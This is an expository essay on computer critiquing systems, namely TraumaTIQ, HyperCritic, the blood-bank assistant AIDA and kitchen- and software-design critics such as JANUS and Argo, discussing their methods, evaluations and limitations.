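Gertner's dissertation follows one of the 97 cases from start to finish, adding some timings because the record had none. The patient has a stab wound just below the breastbone and is barely conscious, but shows no sign of internal injury. TraumAID's plan is to explore the wound to see how deep it goes, test the urine for blood, and listen to the chest for signs of a collapsed lung.

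The doctor instead orders a chest X-ray and a naso-gastric aspiration (drawing out the contents of the stomach through a tube in the nose). TraumaTIQ interprets the X-ray as a search for a collapsed lung, and labels the X-ray premature because nobody has listened to the chest yet. The only reason it has stored for the aspiration is to look for an injury to the gullet. TraumAID has already ruled that goal out, so TraumaTIQ classes the order as a mistake.

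Later, when nobody has explored the wound or listened to the chest, the program comments on both omissions. The doctor then orders a peritoneal lavage. TraumaTIQ infers that she is now checking for the injury that the wound exploration was meant to find. It replaces its comment about the missing wound exploration with one about her choice of procedure. It also points out that she should check the abdomen for scars before the lavage.

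The lavage finds nothing. Because the patient is still barely conscious, TraumAID plans to leave the catheter in and repeat the lavage some hours later. The doctor has not ordered this, and TraumaTIQ classes the omission as critical. Its stock sentence for critical omissions contains the word "immediately", so TraumaTIQ tells her to repeat the lavage immediately, even though it is not due for several hours.

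The aspiration is the more serious problem. Doctors also empty the stomach before a peritoneal lavage to make it safer, and this doctor later ordered one, so she may well have been preparing for it. TraumaTIQ's designers had given it only one reason for the action, so if she was preparing for the lavage, it criticised her for pursuing a goal she never had.

### How well TraumaTIQ did

Gertner and Webber ran the plan recogniser on all 97 cases, which contained 584 actions. Of these, 234 were not in TraumAID's plan when the doctors ordered them. The program could link 15 of the 234 to a goal that TraumAID's plan addressed by other means, and another 69 to a goal that might become relevant later. It could not explain the rest, which made up about a quarter of all the actions. Gertner and Webber report 148 unexplained actions, although their other figures leave 150.

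Some of these were broad tests that doctors order without a specific goal. In other cases the doctor's goal was missing from the program because TraumAID's designers had decided that the program should never pursue it. They had built the knowledge base for making plans, which requires only the goals they approved of, whereas understanding other people's plans also requires the goals they would reject. *ReCognition and Critiquing of Erroneous Agent Actions*, which deals with training for emergencies on ships, starts from a similar point, that one may want to know what a person was trying to achieve even when the action was wrong.

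The count includes every order for which the program found an explanation, whether or not that explanation was right. The case descriptions listed what the doctors did and the results, but not the doctors' reasoning. An order that matched TraumAID's plan counted as understood even if the doctor had ordered it for some other reason.

Gertner then compared TraumaTIQ's comments with the errors that three trauma experts had noted in the same cases. TraumaTIQ made 48.3% of the comments that only one expert made and 70.27% of those that at least two made. The difference was statistically significant, and it is encouraging because a comment that only one expert makes is more likely to reflect personal taste. The program's assessment of the errors in a case also helped to predict the experts' overall rating of the care.

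These results call for caution because the experts had noted errors as a side task while rating the cases on paper, so their lists were probably incomplete. Gertner had also planned to use the same experts' comments to decide which errors TraumaTIQ should treat as serious, and to the extent that she did, the comparison favours the program. The two percentages measure how many of the experts' comments the program reproduced but not how many needless comments it added, which would matter more to a surgeon during an emergency. Gertner did not test whether TraumaTIQ changed what doctors did, leaving that to a planned trial at the Medical College of Pennsylvania.

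### HyperCritic: checking a record task by task

HyperCritic reviewed the treatment of high blood pressure in general practice. Its designer, Johan van der Lei, ruled out any dialogue with the doctor, so the program had to take everything from the computer records that some Dutch general practitioners already kept in place of paper ones. It treated what the doctor had recorded during her normal work as her plan, which removed the extra typing that made ATTENDING inconvenient.

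HyperCritic first interprets the record to find the doctor's decisions, such as starting a drug or changing a dose. It then runs a limited set of checks, which van der Lei calls critiquing tasks, to find conflicts between those decisions and the patient's condition. He divides the tasks into four groups, named preparation, selection, monitoring and responding. No task is specific to a particular drug or disease, and the facts about each drug are stored separately. For example, one selection task runs whenever a doctor starts a new drug, and checks whether the record contains anything that makes the drug unsafe for the patient.

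Suppose a doctor prescribes propranolol to a man whose record mentions asthma. The task for new drugs looks up propranolol in the store of medical facts, finds that people with asthma should avoid it, finds asthma in the record and produces a comment. The program never works out which drug it would have prescribed. When a new drug comes on the market, the program's maintainers can add the facts about it without changing the task. The same update takes more work in a program like ATTENDING, which mixes its medical facts with its rules for criticising.

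In this approach, called analytical critiquing, a doctor can choose any of a dozen drugs without drawing comment as long as her choice passes the checks. But the program depends on a record that she wrote for other purposes. Van der Lei gives the example of researchers who study disease using records collected for billing, and must allow for the possibility that payment affected which diagnoses doctors wrote down. If the man's asthma is missing from his record, HyperCritic will not flag the propranolol.

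In two studies, Van der Lei tested whether such records contain enough information for a critique. In the first, general practitioners each supplied the records of five patients, and a specialist in high blood pressure commented on the treatment. Three other general practitioners and the doctor who had treated the patient then judged whether the comments were relevant. Gertner's comparison did not include the treating doctor's judgment, which is valuable because only that doctor knew what she had been trying to do.

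In the second study, HyperCritic and eight physicians reviewed the same records, and none of them could question the doctor who had treated the patients. According to Gertner's summary, HyperCritic tended to make fewer comments than the physicians and missed several kinds of problem that they raised. The comments it did make correlated quite highly with the physicians' opinions. Since the physicians also had only the records, missing data cannot explain everything HyperCritic overlooked, and some of the gap must come from its medical knowledge or from the tasks themselves.

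### How each method fails

A differential critic tends to criticize good plans that differ from its own, which does the most harm when its own plan is poor. TraumAID's plans were better on average than the care patients received, but the judges still found 4 of the 97 unacceptable. In such cases, the program would criticize a surgeon with a better plan for departing from a worse one. Filtering out harmless differences helps only if the program judges harm correctly, and it does so using the same medical knowledge that produced the bad plan.

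HyperCritic's results illustrate the gaps in an analytical critic's rules. More interviews with experts will not necessarily close them, because experts are poor at describing how they decide. Van der Lei and Mark Musen cite an experiment in which plant pathologists supplied rules for telling soybean diseases apart. A computer derived more accurate rules from cases that the same pathologists had diagnosed.

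Separate rules can also contradict one another, as they did in Harrison and Johnson's anaesthesia program. Gertner describes the same problem in hospital reminder systems, which may also fail to suggest something a patient needs only because he has two conditions at once.

INSPECT, a critic for military air campaign plans, instead checked the structure of a plan for gaps and inconsistencies. An objective with no action to support it is a fault whatever the objective is, so a structural check can find it without working out a better campaign. The same check would also pass a very bad plan if every objective had an action attached. Structural checks are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they leave the planner to judge the substance of the plan.

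Inferring goals makes a critic more tolerant, but a wrong inference can lead it to make a mistaken comment or omit a needed one. The doctor who ordered the aspiration may have received a mistaken comment. An omission could occur with the patient who had blood in the urine. If the surgeon orders a CT scan, TraumaTIQ infers that she is looking for both a broken vertebra and a damaged kidney. But she may have been thinking only of the spine and not have noticed the urine result. Because she ordered the right scan, the program doesn't remind her about the kidney. Giving people the benefit of the doubt hides this kind of error, most easily when their orders look sensible.

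One remedy is to have people reveal more of their reasoning as they work, as AIDA did through the marks that blood-bank staff made on the screen. Another is to ask them about their goals. An anaesthetist planning tomorrow's operation could answer in a few seconds, but a surgeon treating a bleeding patient may not want to be asked.

### Plans in free text

ATTENDING needed menus and TraumaTIQ needed a nurse to fill in an electronic form, because neither could read a doctor's notes. A language model can read them, so if the surgeon's note reads "CT for spine, also haematuria", the model has both of her reasons and does not have to infer them. It can also propose purposes that no designer listed. TraumaTIQ had only one explanation to offer, but a model trained on text about peritoneal lavage might suggest that the doctor was emptying the stomach to prepare for one.

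This addresses one cause of TraumaTIQ's failures, the goals missing from its knowledge base, but it helps less with reasons doctors never write down. If the note reads only "CT abdomen", a language model has the same limited evidence as TraumaTIQ, and knowing more possible reasons for a scan makes it harder to choose between them. It may also produce a convincing purpose for a test the doctor ordered out of habit. A longer note is not always a better guide, since people sometimes decide first and then write down the reason that sounds best.

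Reading the note also doesn't settle which differences matter. The experts who reviewed the trauma cases rarely agreed about individual errors, so a model that learns from such experts learns from conflicting judgments. Its guesses about what each order is for are easier to test. Researchers could ask doctors to record the purpose of each order, hide the answers from the model, and count how often it guesses correctly, including for orders it would have approved without comment.

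## AIDA: two experiments in blood banks

In the 1990s a group at Ohio State University tested some of Perry Miller's claims about having people propose first. Their program, the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), comments on the work of technologists in hospital blood banks. A patient's blood either contains a given antibody or does not, so researchers can give several technologists the same test results and count the wrong answers. Errors are harder to count in trauma care, where surgeons may disagree about whether a patient needed a scan.

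### How technologists identify an antibody

Red blood cells carry molecules called antigens on their surface. The best-known ones determine whether someone's blood group is A, B, AB or O, but there are many others, such as D, E, e and K. A woman whose cells lack one of these antigens may form an antibody against it after a transfusion, or after carrying a baby whose cells have it. If she later receives blood with the same antigen, her antibody can destroy the transfused cells. Antibodies are named after the antigen they target, so anti-e attacks cells that carry e.

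In the magazine article *Computers to aid blood typing*, Phil Smith, one of AIDA's designers, says that more than 400 such antibodies are possible, although fewer than a tenth of people have an unusual one. Hospitals still have to look for them in every patient who may need a transfusion, as Rhees teaches University of Utah students in *Introduction to Antibody Identification*.

The technologist cannot see an antibody directly, so she mixes the patient's plasma, the liquid part of the blood, with red cells whose antigens she knows, and looks for clumping. She checks under three conditions, called phases. In the first she spins the tube immediately, and in the second she warms it to body temperature. In the third she adds a reagent that links cells coated with antibody, which can reveal a reaction she could not otherwise see.

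A training example from the New York Blood Center (2022) begins with three test cells. This table gives eight of the 28 antigens listed for each cell, with a plus sign where the cell carries the antigen:

| Test cell | D | C | E | e | Fya | Jkb | S | s | Reaction with the patient's plasma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | + | + | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | Clumps in the third phase |
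| II | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | + | + | + | Clumps in the third phase |
| III | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | + | + | None in any phase |

Cell III carries e, and it does not clump in any phase. If the plasma contained anti-e, the antibody should have attached to this cell, so the technologist rules anti-e out.

The absence of E makes this inference safer. E and e are alternative versions of the same antigen, and a person inherits one from each parent. A cell with e and no E comes from someone who inherited e twice, so it normally carries a double dose of e. Cell III carries both S and s, so it has only a single dose of each, and some antibodies react weakly or not at all with a single dose. UPMC's *Case 101 -- Abnormal Preoperative RBC Type and Crossmatch Testing*, a teaching case from Pittsburgh, therefore warns that only double-dose cells can rule out an antibody unequivocally. So the lack of clumping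 with Cell III justifies crossing out anti-e but not anti-s.

The technologist then looks for an antibody that would explain the two reactions. D, Fya and Jkb are each present on cells I and II and absent from cell III, so an antibody against any one of them would produce this pattern. Two antibodies together could also produce it, with anti-C clumping cell I and anti-E clumping cell II. To tell these possibilities apart, she tests the plasma against a panel, a larger set of cells with different combinations of antigens.

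One antibody can also hide another. If the patient does have anti-D, every D-positive cell will clump, whatever else is in the plasma, so the technologist can't tell from cells I and II whether the patient also has anti-C or anti-E. To find out, the technologist needs cells that carry C or E but lack D. Smith, Obradovich and colleagues (1998) call this problem masking, and describe both masking and unreliable data as typical of tasks in which someone infers causes from observations.

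### When no reaction means nothing

Even the rule-out of anti-e can be wrong. If the patient has very little of the antibody left years after the transfusion that caused it, a double-dose cell may not clump visibly. A technologist who applied the rule as taught would then rule out an antibody the patient has. Most donors carry e, so the blood she chose would probably carry it too.

The test cell may also be at fault. AABB, the American association for blood banks, notes that red cells lose antigens as they age, even in a refrigerator. For weak reactions, it suggests steps such as using fresher cells, choosing cells with a double dose of the antigen, and testing in another phase, since some antibodies react better in the cold. Laboratories sometimes treat cells with enzymes to strengthen certain reactions, but the enzymes destroy Fya, so a treated cell that does not react is not evidence against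 anti-Fya.

This makes the task awkward to program. The basic rule takes one line of code, which looks for a cell that carries the antigen and did not react. But deciding whether to trust the missing reaction takes knowledge of doses, phases, enzymes and the strength of the other reactions. A program with only the basic rule would cross out dozens of antibodies correctly, but if the patient had a weak antibody, it would cross that out too.

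People also find it hard. Strohm, Smith and colleagues (1991) analysed technologists' errors before the team ran its experiments. Sixteen were clerical errors or slips (small mistakes and lapses of memory), and others came from faulty rule-outs. The researchers proposed a computer aid that would detect wrong rule-outs and missing test results. They also suggested prompt review of the work before a transfusion and a better layout for the panels, neither of which needs an expert system.

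### How AIDA follows the work

On paper, a technologist crosses out antibodies on a printed grid. AIDA moved the grid to a screen and let her mark her conclusions there. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*, by T. E. Miller (not the Miller who designed ATTENDING), Smith and colleagues (1993), describes the marks in the program's teaching version. The technologist can label each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, each with its own colour. The labels carry over when she opens another set of results, so she does not have to copy or remember them.

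The marks also give AIDA a running record of the technologist's reasoning, without ATTENDING's extra data entry or TraumaTIQ's guesswork. She has her own reason to make them, since they help her keep track of a long elimination. Once she marks anti-s as ruled out while looking at cell III, the program has a record of her conclusion and can probably identify the result she relied on.

The record is still incomplete, because a technologist can do the elimination in her head and enter only the final answer, which leaves the program little to check until the end. The marks also record her conclusions but not her reasons, so if she rules out the right antibody because she misread the row above, her mark looks the same as one based on sound reasoning.

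AIDA is an active and incremental critic, so it comments as soon as it detects a wrong mark. Someone who wrongly rules out anti-s in the second minute would otherwise spend the next ten minutes trying to explain the reactions with the remaining antibodies.

Miller and colleagues reproduce a comment on this mistake. According to the comment, the cell the user relied on carries both S and s, so it may react more weakly than a cell with a double dose of s, or fail to react even when anti-s is present. Ruling out anti-s with it is therefore risky. A technologist can check each step of this reasoning against the grid in front of her and, if she disagrees, identify the step she disputes.

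AIDA checks for omissions as well as wrong marks. A technologist may fail to rule out an antibody that the results exclude, or give her answer before she has ruled out the alternatives. In the New York example, someone who answered anti-D after three cells would have left anti-C and anti-E untested. Omissions are easier to judge here than in TraumaTIQ's emergencies, because a technologist who submits an answer declares that she has finished.

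The final answer can also be wrong in ways that don't show up in any single mark, so the teaching version tests whether it is plausible. It checks how often the antibody, or combination of antibodies, occurs in patients of this kind. For example, anti-C alone is rare in someone who is Rh-negative (whose cells lack D). It also checks how likely the observed reactions would be if the answer were true. Anti-K, for instance, would be unlikely to cause strong reactions in the immediate spin alone.

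These two checks correspond to the two parts of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(answer | results) ∝ P(answer) × P(results | answer)

The probability of an answer, given the results, is proportional to how common the answer is multiplied by how well it predicts the results. If one antibody predicts the reactions twice as well as another but is a tenth as common, the more common one is still five times as likely. Miller and colleagues report that an expert they worked with calls implausible answers "unicorns" and advises anyone who reaches one by the normal method to go back and check more closely.

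AIDA's method is closest to differential critiquing, but it compares the user's conclusions with an expert model's one inference at a time. Technologists can therefore work through the cells in different orders, and the program can still check whether cell III justifies ruling out anti-s.

This also helps explain how a critic could work for a kind of diagnosis, despite Rhein-Desel and Puppe's doubts. Identifying an antibody has a right answer, but technologists reach it through many small inferences that they already write down. A physician who suspects a rare disease from the way a patient walks leaves no such record.

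### Designing for the program's own mistakes

AIDA's designers assumed that the program would sometimes be wrong. As one precaution, they had it warn the technologist about types of case that its knowledge covered poorly. Cases with weak reactions are probably one such type, since weak reactions make ruling out antibodies less reliable, and the rest of the work depends on that step. The warning gives the technologist a reason to rely less on the program's comments and to be less reassured when it makes none.

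Such a warning requires the designers to know where the gaps are. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes another approach, in which the program warns the user whenever a case is unusual. In an early test on a medical expert system with 600 rules, this approach caught every error the system made, but it also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. That was a clear improvement for a laboratory that would otherwise have had to check every report. A technologist who was already doing the case herself would welcome it less, and might well stop reading the warnings before the first one that mattered.

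AIDA's other precaution was to require converging evidence, meaning several kinds of evidence that point to the same answer. Blood banks already had procedures for this, such as the "3+3 rule". NSCC's *Antibody Identification, Exclusions and Confirmations*, a textbook chapter from a community college in Nova Scotia, explains that to confirm one antibody, the technologist needs three cells that carry the antigen and react, and three that lack it and do not react.

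The rule keeps the probability of a chance match to 5%. There are 20 ways to choose three cells from six, so if three of the six clumped for reasons unrelated to the antigen, the chance that they would be exactly the three that carry it is 1 in 20. With two cells of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 6, which is too high. Even 5% is a weak safeguard for someone considering 20 antigens at once. One of them may well match by luck, so she still has to rule out the others.

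If she suspects two antibodies, the cells must also distinguish between them. In NSCC's example of anti-K and anti-E, she needs three reacting cells that carry K but not E, three reacting cells that carry E but not K, and three non-reacting cells that carry neither.

The patient's own red cells provide a different kind of evidence. People do not normally make antibodies against antigens they carry, so a patient with anti-Fya should lack Fya, and the technologist can test for this directly. The result does not depend on how strongly the patient's plasma reacts, so it is useful in the cases where rule-outs fail. If the technologist has crossed out a weak anti-Fya and settled on anti-Jkb, but the patient's cells carry Jkb, she knows that something has gone wrong, even if the program has no rule about weak reactions.

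Converging evidence protects against a program's errors only when the pieces of evidence fail for different reasons. Ten cells from one ageing batch, for example, might all have lost the same antigen. If somebody mislabelled the patient's tube, all the tests will give consistent results, but for the wrong patient.

### The pilot: doing part of the work or checking it

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) reports a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists. It compared a program that completed subtasks automatically on request with one that critiqued the technologists while they did the analysis themselves. The design that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the one that critiqued.

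The first arrangement is partial automation, since the person remains in charge and decides what to delegate. It seems like a sensible compromise because the machine takes over a tedious chore, such as crossing out antibodies, and leaves the interpretation to a trained person.

When the program does the rule-outs, the technologist skips the step in which she would have noticed that something was odd. Suppose she asks it to do them for a patient whose plasma gives only faint reactions. The program applies its usual rule, and the 20 antibodies it rules out change colour at once, including the one the patient has. She then looks for the best explanation among those that remain. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the wrong rule-out from the 19 correct ones, so she would have to repeat the work she delegated to find it.

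With the critic, she goes through the cells herself and sees how faint the reactions are. She may leave several antibodies open. If the program has the same faulty rule, it may wrongly object that she should have ruled one of them out, but she has just made that decision and can defend it. In an earlier conference paper, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) similarly write that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, while the computer can monitor theirs.

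That explanation is plausible, but the pilot does not rule out a more mundane one. Unlike a critic, a tool that completes subtasks does not check the technologist's work, so it would not catch a slip she made in the part she did herself. Some or all of the additional errors could therefore be ordinary slips that a critic would have pointed out, rather than the result of reduced vigilance. A fairer comparison would add a person or program to check the final answers in the partly automated group, as the critic did in the other.

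Because delegation was on request, each technologist could decide how much to delegate, and the less confident ones might have delegated more. The comparison between the two designs is still fair if technologists were assigned to them at random. But if the people who delegated most within one group also made more mistakes, delegation may not have been the cause.

The pilot also did not test a machine that works out the whole answer, so it gives no direct evidence about how technologists would use one. A technologist who receives a finished answer, such as "anti-Fya", might check it against the panel from the beginning, which takes a few minutes and has a clear end, or she might accept it at a glance. Researchers began to compare complete machine answers with human-first work in later trials.

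The pilot study had only 32 participants. If the team divided them evenly, each design had 16 users, and two or three people who were unusually good or bad at the task could noticeably shift the result, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

### The larger study: critic on, critic off

The team next tested whether the critic helped. Thirty-seven practitioners from seven hospitals each solved four test cases, some with AIDA's critiquing turned on and the rest with it off. *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*, published in *Human Factors* in 1999, reports the experiment in full.

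On three of the four cases, nobody who had the critic gave a wrong answer. The team had chosen the other case because AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate for it. On that case, people with the critic made 31% fewer errors than people without it. The 1995 conference paper describes the work as one of the few evaluations of critiquing with practitioners on a real task.

This is much better evidence than anyone had for ATTENDING or TraumaTIQ. The participants were the people who would use such a program, they came from several laboratories, and the measure was whether they found the right antibody.

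Because the group was small, making no errors on a single case is compatible with a true error rate well above zero. Suppose 18 of the 37 people used the critic. If their true error rate on a case were 15%, they would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors. Three cases without errors are more convincing, but the same 18 people solved all three, so the results do not amount to 54 separate trials.

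The result also can't be credited to any single feature of the critic. Its users received immediate comments on their marks, demands for further evidence and warnings about the program's limits, while the comparison group received none of these. Any one of them might account for most of the effect. A printed checklist could make the demands for further evidence without an expert system. To find out which feature mattered most, the team would have had to test them separately, with several times as many technologists.

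The case that exceeded AIDA's knowledge is the most interesting because it bears on the central claim for critics, that people who do their own work can cope when the machine is wrong. Technologists who trusted the program too much might have done worse than those with no help. Those who used the program seem to have done better, but the 1995 paper calls the improvement on this case a "trend", a word researchers normally use for a difference that falls short of statistical significance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the study found no sign of harm.

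They may have coped because they were doing the analysis themselves and so recognised the difficulty, as the theory of critiquing predicts. Or they may have coped because they had read a warning that the program was unreliable on cases of this kind. The second explanation would be useful to designers, but it would be better evidence for honest labelling than for having people propose first, since a program that gives complete answers could carry the same warning.

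The case may also not have tested brittleness in the usual sense, because AIDA's designers knew about this gap and could write a warning about it and select a case to match. A program in daily use will also be used for patients with peculiarities nobody anticipated, and it cannot warn about those. Demands for converging evidence might still help, because they do not depend on anyone having predicted the fault.

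### Figures that do not match

Accounts of the two studies differ on several numbers. The pilot's figure is sometimes given as 31%, but the 1996 paper gives 29%, which is the figure to use. The confusion probably comes from the larger study, where 31% is the reduction in errors on the difficult case. The two figures describe different comparisons and are close only by coincidence.

The publication dates are also confusing. The pilot's paper is dated 2020 online because the journal reissued its back issues, but Smith lists it under 1996 in *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*. The conference paper on the larger study, which compared critic with no critic, came out in 1995, before the pilot's paper. A draft of a later handbook chapter describing the work is also online, but the research papers are more reliable where the accounts differ.

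The p-values differ as well. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the critic had no effect. The smallest published value, below 0.000005, comes from the 1995 paper and covers all four cases together. It does not apply to any single case, least of all the difficult one, for which the same paper reports only a trend. A test of one case uses 37 answers and a test of all four uses 148, so a larger p-value for one case does not contradict the smaller one for all four.

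Publications also differ on which of the four cases AIDA could not fully handle. This does not affect the main result, since they all report one such case and no errors by the critic's users on the other three. It would matter to anyone studying the case itself, for example to work out whether a weak reaction or a masked antibody caused the trouble.

A more important ambiguity is whether the 31% reduction is relative or in percentage points. If half the people without the critic got the difficult case wrong, a relative reduction would mean that about 35% of the critic's users got it wrong, while a reduction in percentage points would mean that 19% did. The pilot's 29% is ambiguous in the same way.

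### Putting the two results together

The two studies do not support a ranking with the critic first, no help second and partial automation last, because neither compared partial automation with no help.

The headline figure of 29% is consistent with two very different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that technologists get 40 cases in 100 wrong when working alone and 10 when using the critic. If partial automation produces 29% more errors than the critic in relative terms, its users get about 13 wrong. That is slightly worse than the critic and far better than working alone, so a hospital that could afford only the partly automated program should buy it. If 29% means percentage points, its users get 39 wrong, and the program is almost worthless.

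A single experiment could rank four arrangements by giving the same cases to four similar groups of technologists, one with no help, one with a critic, one with subtasks done on request and one with a complete machine answer. It would need to include some cases that the program got wrong in ways the participants had not been told about. It would also need more than 37 people, since dividing 37 among four groups would leave only about nine in each.

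How long people use the program could matter as much as how many people are studied. A technologist in an experiment knows she is being studied, and she solves only a handful of cases with an unfamiliar program. After a year in which AIDA has caught her slips and seldom been wrong, she may start to mark antibodies quickly and wait to see whether it flags an error. She would still propose an answer first, but with less thought, and she could more easily miss a weak antibody that the program had no rule for. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* notes that students and laboratory staff already have the most difficulty with weak and multiple antibodies.

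## JANUS and other critics built into design software

Researchers could count how often AIDA's users got the answer wrong, but they can't score kitchen designs that way because there is no single correct design. A family might like several very different floor plans and dislike another that breaks no rule.

Gerhard Fischer's group at the University of Colorado built critics for work of this kind, and kitchen design became the group's standard example. In *Embedding Critics in Design Environments*, Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues describe the situation using design theorist Horst Rittel's phrase "symmetry of ignorance". The designer knows about plumbing and building codes, the homeowner knows who cooks and how, and neither knows enough to settle the design alone. They take turns proposing ideas and objecting to them. The group wanted a program that could also raise objections, while people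 kept making the proposals.

The right place for a dishwasher can depend on who will load it, so the program has to give reasons that the designer can weigh and perhaps reject.

### How JANUS comments on a floor plan

JANUS has two connected parts. In one, the designer builds a floor plan by choosing cabinets, counters and appliances and placing them in the room. The other is a collection of linked texts that gives arguments for and against common design choices, arranged under questions such as where the dishwasher should go.

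Each of the program's rules has a condition and an action. The condition describes a spatial relationship between units, such as "near", "far" or "next to". When the layout meets the condition, the action displays a short message, which the designer can select to open the arguments behind it.

Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues give an example from HYDRA, the successor to JANUS, in *Embedding Computer-Based Critics in the Contexts of Design*. A designer called Bob is planning a kitchen and puts the dishwasher next to a cabinet. HYDRA displays the message "The dishwasher is too far from the sink." Bob opens the argument behind the message and reads that plumbing guidelines require the dishwasher to be within one metre of the sink, so he moves it to the sink's right-hand side. He could also call up an example or counter-example of the principle from a catalogue of past kitchens.

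Some kitchen rules involve more than two units. Designers traditionally limit the "work triangle", the total distance between the sink, the stove and the refrigerator. Suppose a program sets the limit at 8 metres and the three distances in Bob's plan are 2.4, 2.9 and 3.3 metres. The program would flag the 8.6-metre total, but Bob couldn't tell from it which appliance to move. Pushing the refrigerator up against the stove would shorten the triangle but leave no counter between them for a hot pan. The total distance doesn't show whether the shorter walk is worth the lost counter.

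Fischer and colleagues describe a study in which both amateur and expert kitchen designers benefited from the program's comments, although it had only 24 rules, far too few to design a kitchen automatically. Benefit is hard to define, though, because a layout that satisfies more of the rules is not necessarily one the family would prefer.

JANUS also gave irrelevant advice, because its designers had built in only one goal, a "good" kitchen, meaning one that followed commonly accepted practice. It could not take account of a client who lived alone and rarely cooked.

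### Rules that depend on the client

HYDRA added a questionnaire based on the ones that professional kitchen designers give their customers. It covers details such as the size of the family and whether the main cook is right- or left-handed. Bob can change the answers as he works. The rules that apply to every kitchen, such as the one-metre limit, are called *generic critics*. The answers switch on additional rules, called *specific critics*.

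Bob has recorded that the Smiths' main cook is left-handed. When he moves the dishwasher to the right of the sink, a specific critic recommends putting it on the left because that would suit the way a left-handed person works, and he moves it again.

HYDRA produces this rule by matching labels. The answer about the cook has the label "left-handedness", and so does one of the stored arguments for putting a dishwasher to the left of a sink, so the program turns that argument into an active rule. If Bob changes his answer, HYDRA repeats the matching and the rule may disappear. He can also mark some answers as more important than others, and each message has a number indicating its relevance.

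Then Bob remembers that the Smiths are remodelling mainly to raise the value of their house, which they expect to sell in two years. He switches to HYDRA's resale-value "perspective", a named set of rules and arguments for judging a design from one point of view. The dishwasher rule now recommends the right-hand side, because most buyers are right-handed. Rules that change with the perspective are called *interpretive critics*. Perspectives can build on each other, so Bob could create one for the Smiths that starts with the resale rules and changes a few.

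The dishwasher moves three times, and there is a sensible argument for each move. The example illustrates well why a design critic needs more than one standard of judgement. But the scenario is invented, and Bob obeys every message in it, so it isn't evidence that real designers would weigh the arguments.

It also shows a weakness in the method, which depended on Bob remembering that the Smiths were going to sell. If he had forgotten, HYDRA would have kept recommending a left-handed kitchen despite the sale. A specification makes comments more relevant only if someone has entered the facts that matter, and people often don't know which facts those are when they start a design.

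### People called FRAMER too late

Before it worked on kitchen design, Fischer's group built LISP-CRITIC, which suggested improvements to Lisp programs. A programmer could ask it to make code easier to read or faster to run. It could not help her decide whether the code solved her problem, because it contained no knowledge of the code's subject.

FRAMER, another of the group's programs, helped people design windows and menus for software. Its rules checked whether a design was complete and followed the style guidelines. At first it was a passive critic. Fischer and colleagues report that users often asked for its comments only when they thought they had finished, and by then repairs took too much work. For instance, someone who had forgotten the menu bar might already have filled its space with windows.

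In a later study with the same software, an active version worked better because it detected problems early. The two versions were tested in successive studies, so other differences could have contributed. But the main observation is believable without the comparison, because people who see nothing wrong with a design have little reason to ask for criticism.

Active critics had problems too. Professional designers told the group, or showed as they worked, that a comment at the wrong moment could break their concentration. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a designer who is deciding where to put the refrigerator when a message recommends a double-bowl sink over a single one. The advice may be good, but it interrupts her thinking about the refrigerator. Hospitals later had the same problem on a much larger scale with drug-order alerts.

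FRAMER reduced such interruptions by dividing the work into a checklist of tasks and linking its comments to the current task. According to Robbins, it also worded its comments as things to do, such as "Add a menu bar", and sometimes offered a button that made the change.

More worryingly, many FRAMER users did not understand why a suggestion would help them, and they tended to follow such suggestions whether or not they suited the design. This is one reason the group linked each message to a fuller argument. It is also a reason to doubt that designers remain in charge of decisions merely because they are free to ignore the critic. A "fix" button probably makes the problem worse, because it lets designers accept a suggestion faster than they can read the explanation.

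### Guidance before the mistake

Silverman and Mezher went further than the FRAMER findings, arguing that the accepted theory of critiquing was wrong to rely on correcting experts after they had finished. In engineering, an undetected design error can lead to high manufacturing costs or a fatal accident, and people can do less about an error the later they find it.

They knew the problem from CLEER, a program for placing antennas on military ships. An antenna's position affects how well it works, whether it interferes with other equipment on board and how visible the ship is to radar. The designer placed the antennas on a computer model, pressed "Evaluate" and read a list of comments. These included some praise, which designers largely ignored.

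Silverman and Mezher proposed a group of cooperating aids to replace the single critic at the end. In Robbins's summary, *influencers* would guide the designer before or during a task, usually by colouring parts of the drawing to show where she could put something. *Debiasers* would comment after a mistake, as most critics do, and *directors* would take her through the steps of correcting it.

The word "debiaser" reflects a view of why experts go wrong. Silverman and Wenig distinguish between experts who fail to use knowledge they have and those who never had it. An engineer who understands interference but has copied the layout of the last ship she worked on may need only a reminder. If she has never heard of the new radar on this ship, the program has to teach her about it.

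One program in Robbins's survey, SEDAR, did try to prevent errors. It helped engineers design flat and low-slope roofs. About 5% of such roofs in the United States failed prematurely, partly because of design errors. As soon as an engineer began to place a piece of mechanical equipment, SEDAR marked the areas of the roof where the equipment could not go.

This spares the engineer from having to undo her work, but it loses part of what distinguishes critiquing, because she sees the program's view before she has committed to a position. For that decision, the order is closer to machine-first. That seems worthwhile when the rule is a required clearance around a roof vent, since letting her get it wrong would achieve little. It is less suitable for matters of judgement. If HYDRA had shaded everything to the right of the sink as soon as Bob picked up the dishwasher, he might never have considered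 the arrangement that suited the Smiths' plan to sell.

The argument against after-task criticism is therefore stronger than the argument for any particular replacement. Silverman and Wenig acknowledged in 1993 that no theory specified which kind of correction suited which kind of error, and said researchers would have to find out by experiment.

### Argo's to-do list

Jason Robbins and his colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tried a different compromise in Argo, a family of tools for designing software. Argo's critics check the design continuously to detect problems early, but to avoid interrupting the designer, they put their comments in a "to do" list that she can open when she reaches a natural pause.

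This suits the way software designs grow. A new class (a template for one kind of object in a program) has no name or contents when a designer adds it to a diagram, so several critics immediately flag it. Their comments disappear as she fills in the details. The comments would be maddening as pop-up messages, but in a list they serve as reminders of unfinished work. Designers need these reminders because they tend to jump to whichever task is easiest to think about next and may forget the ones they put off.

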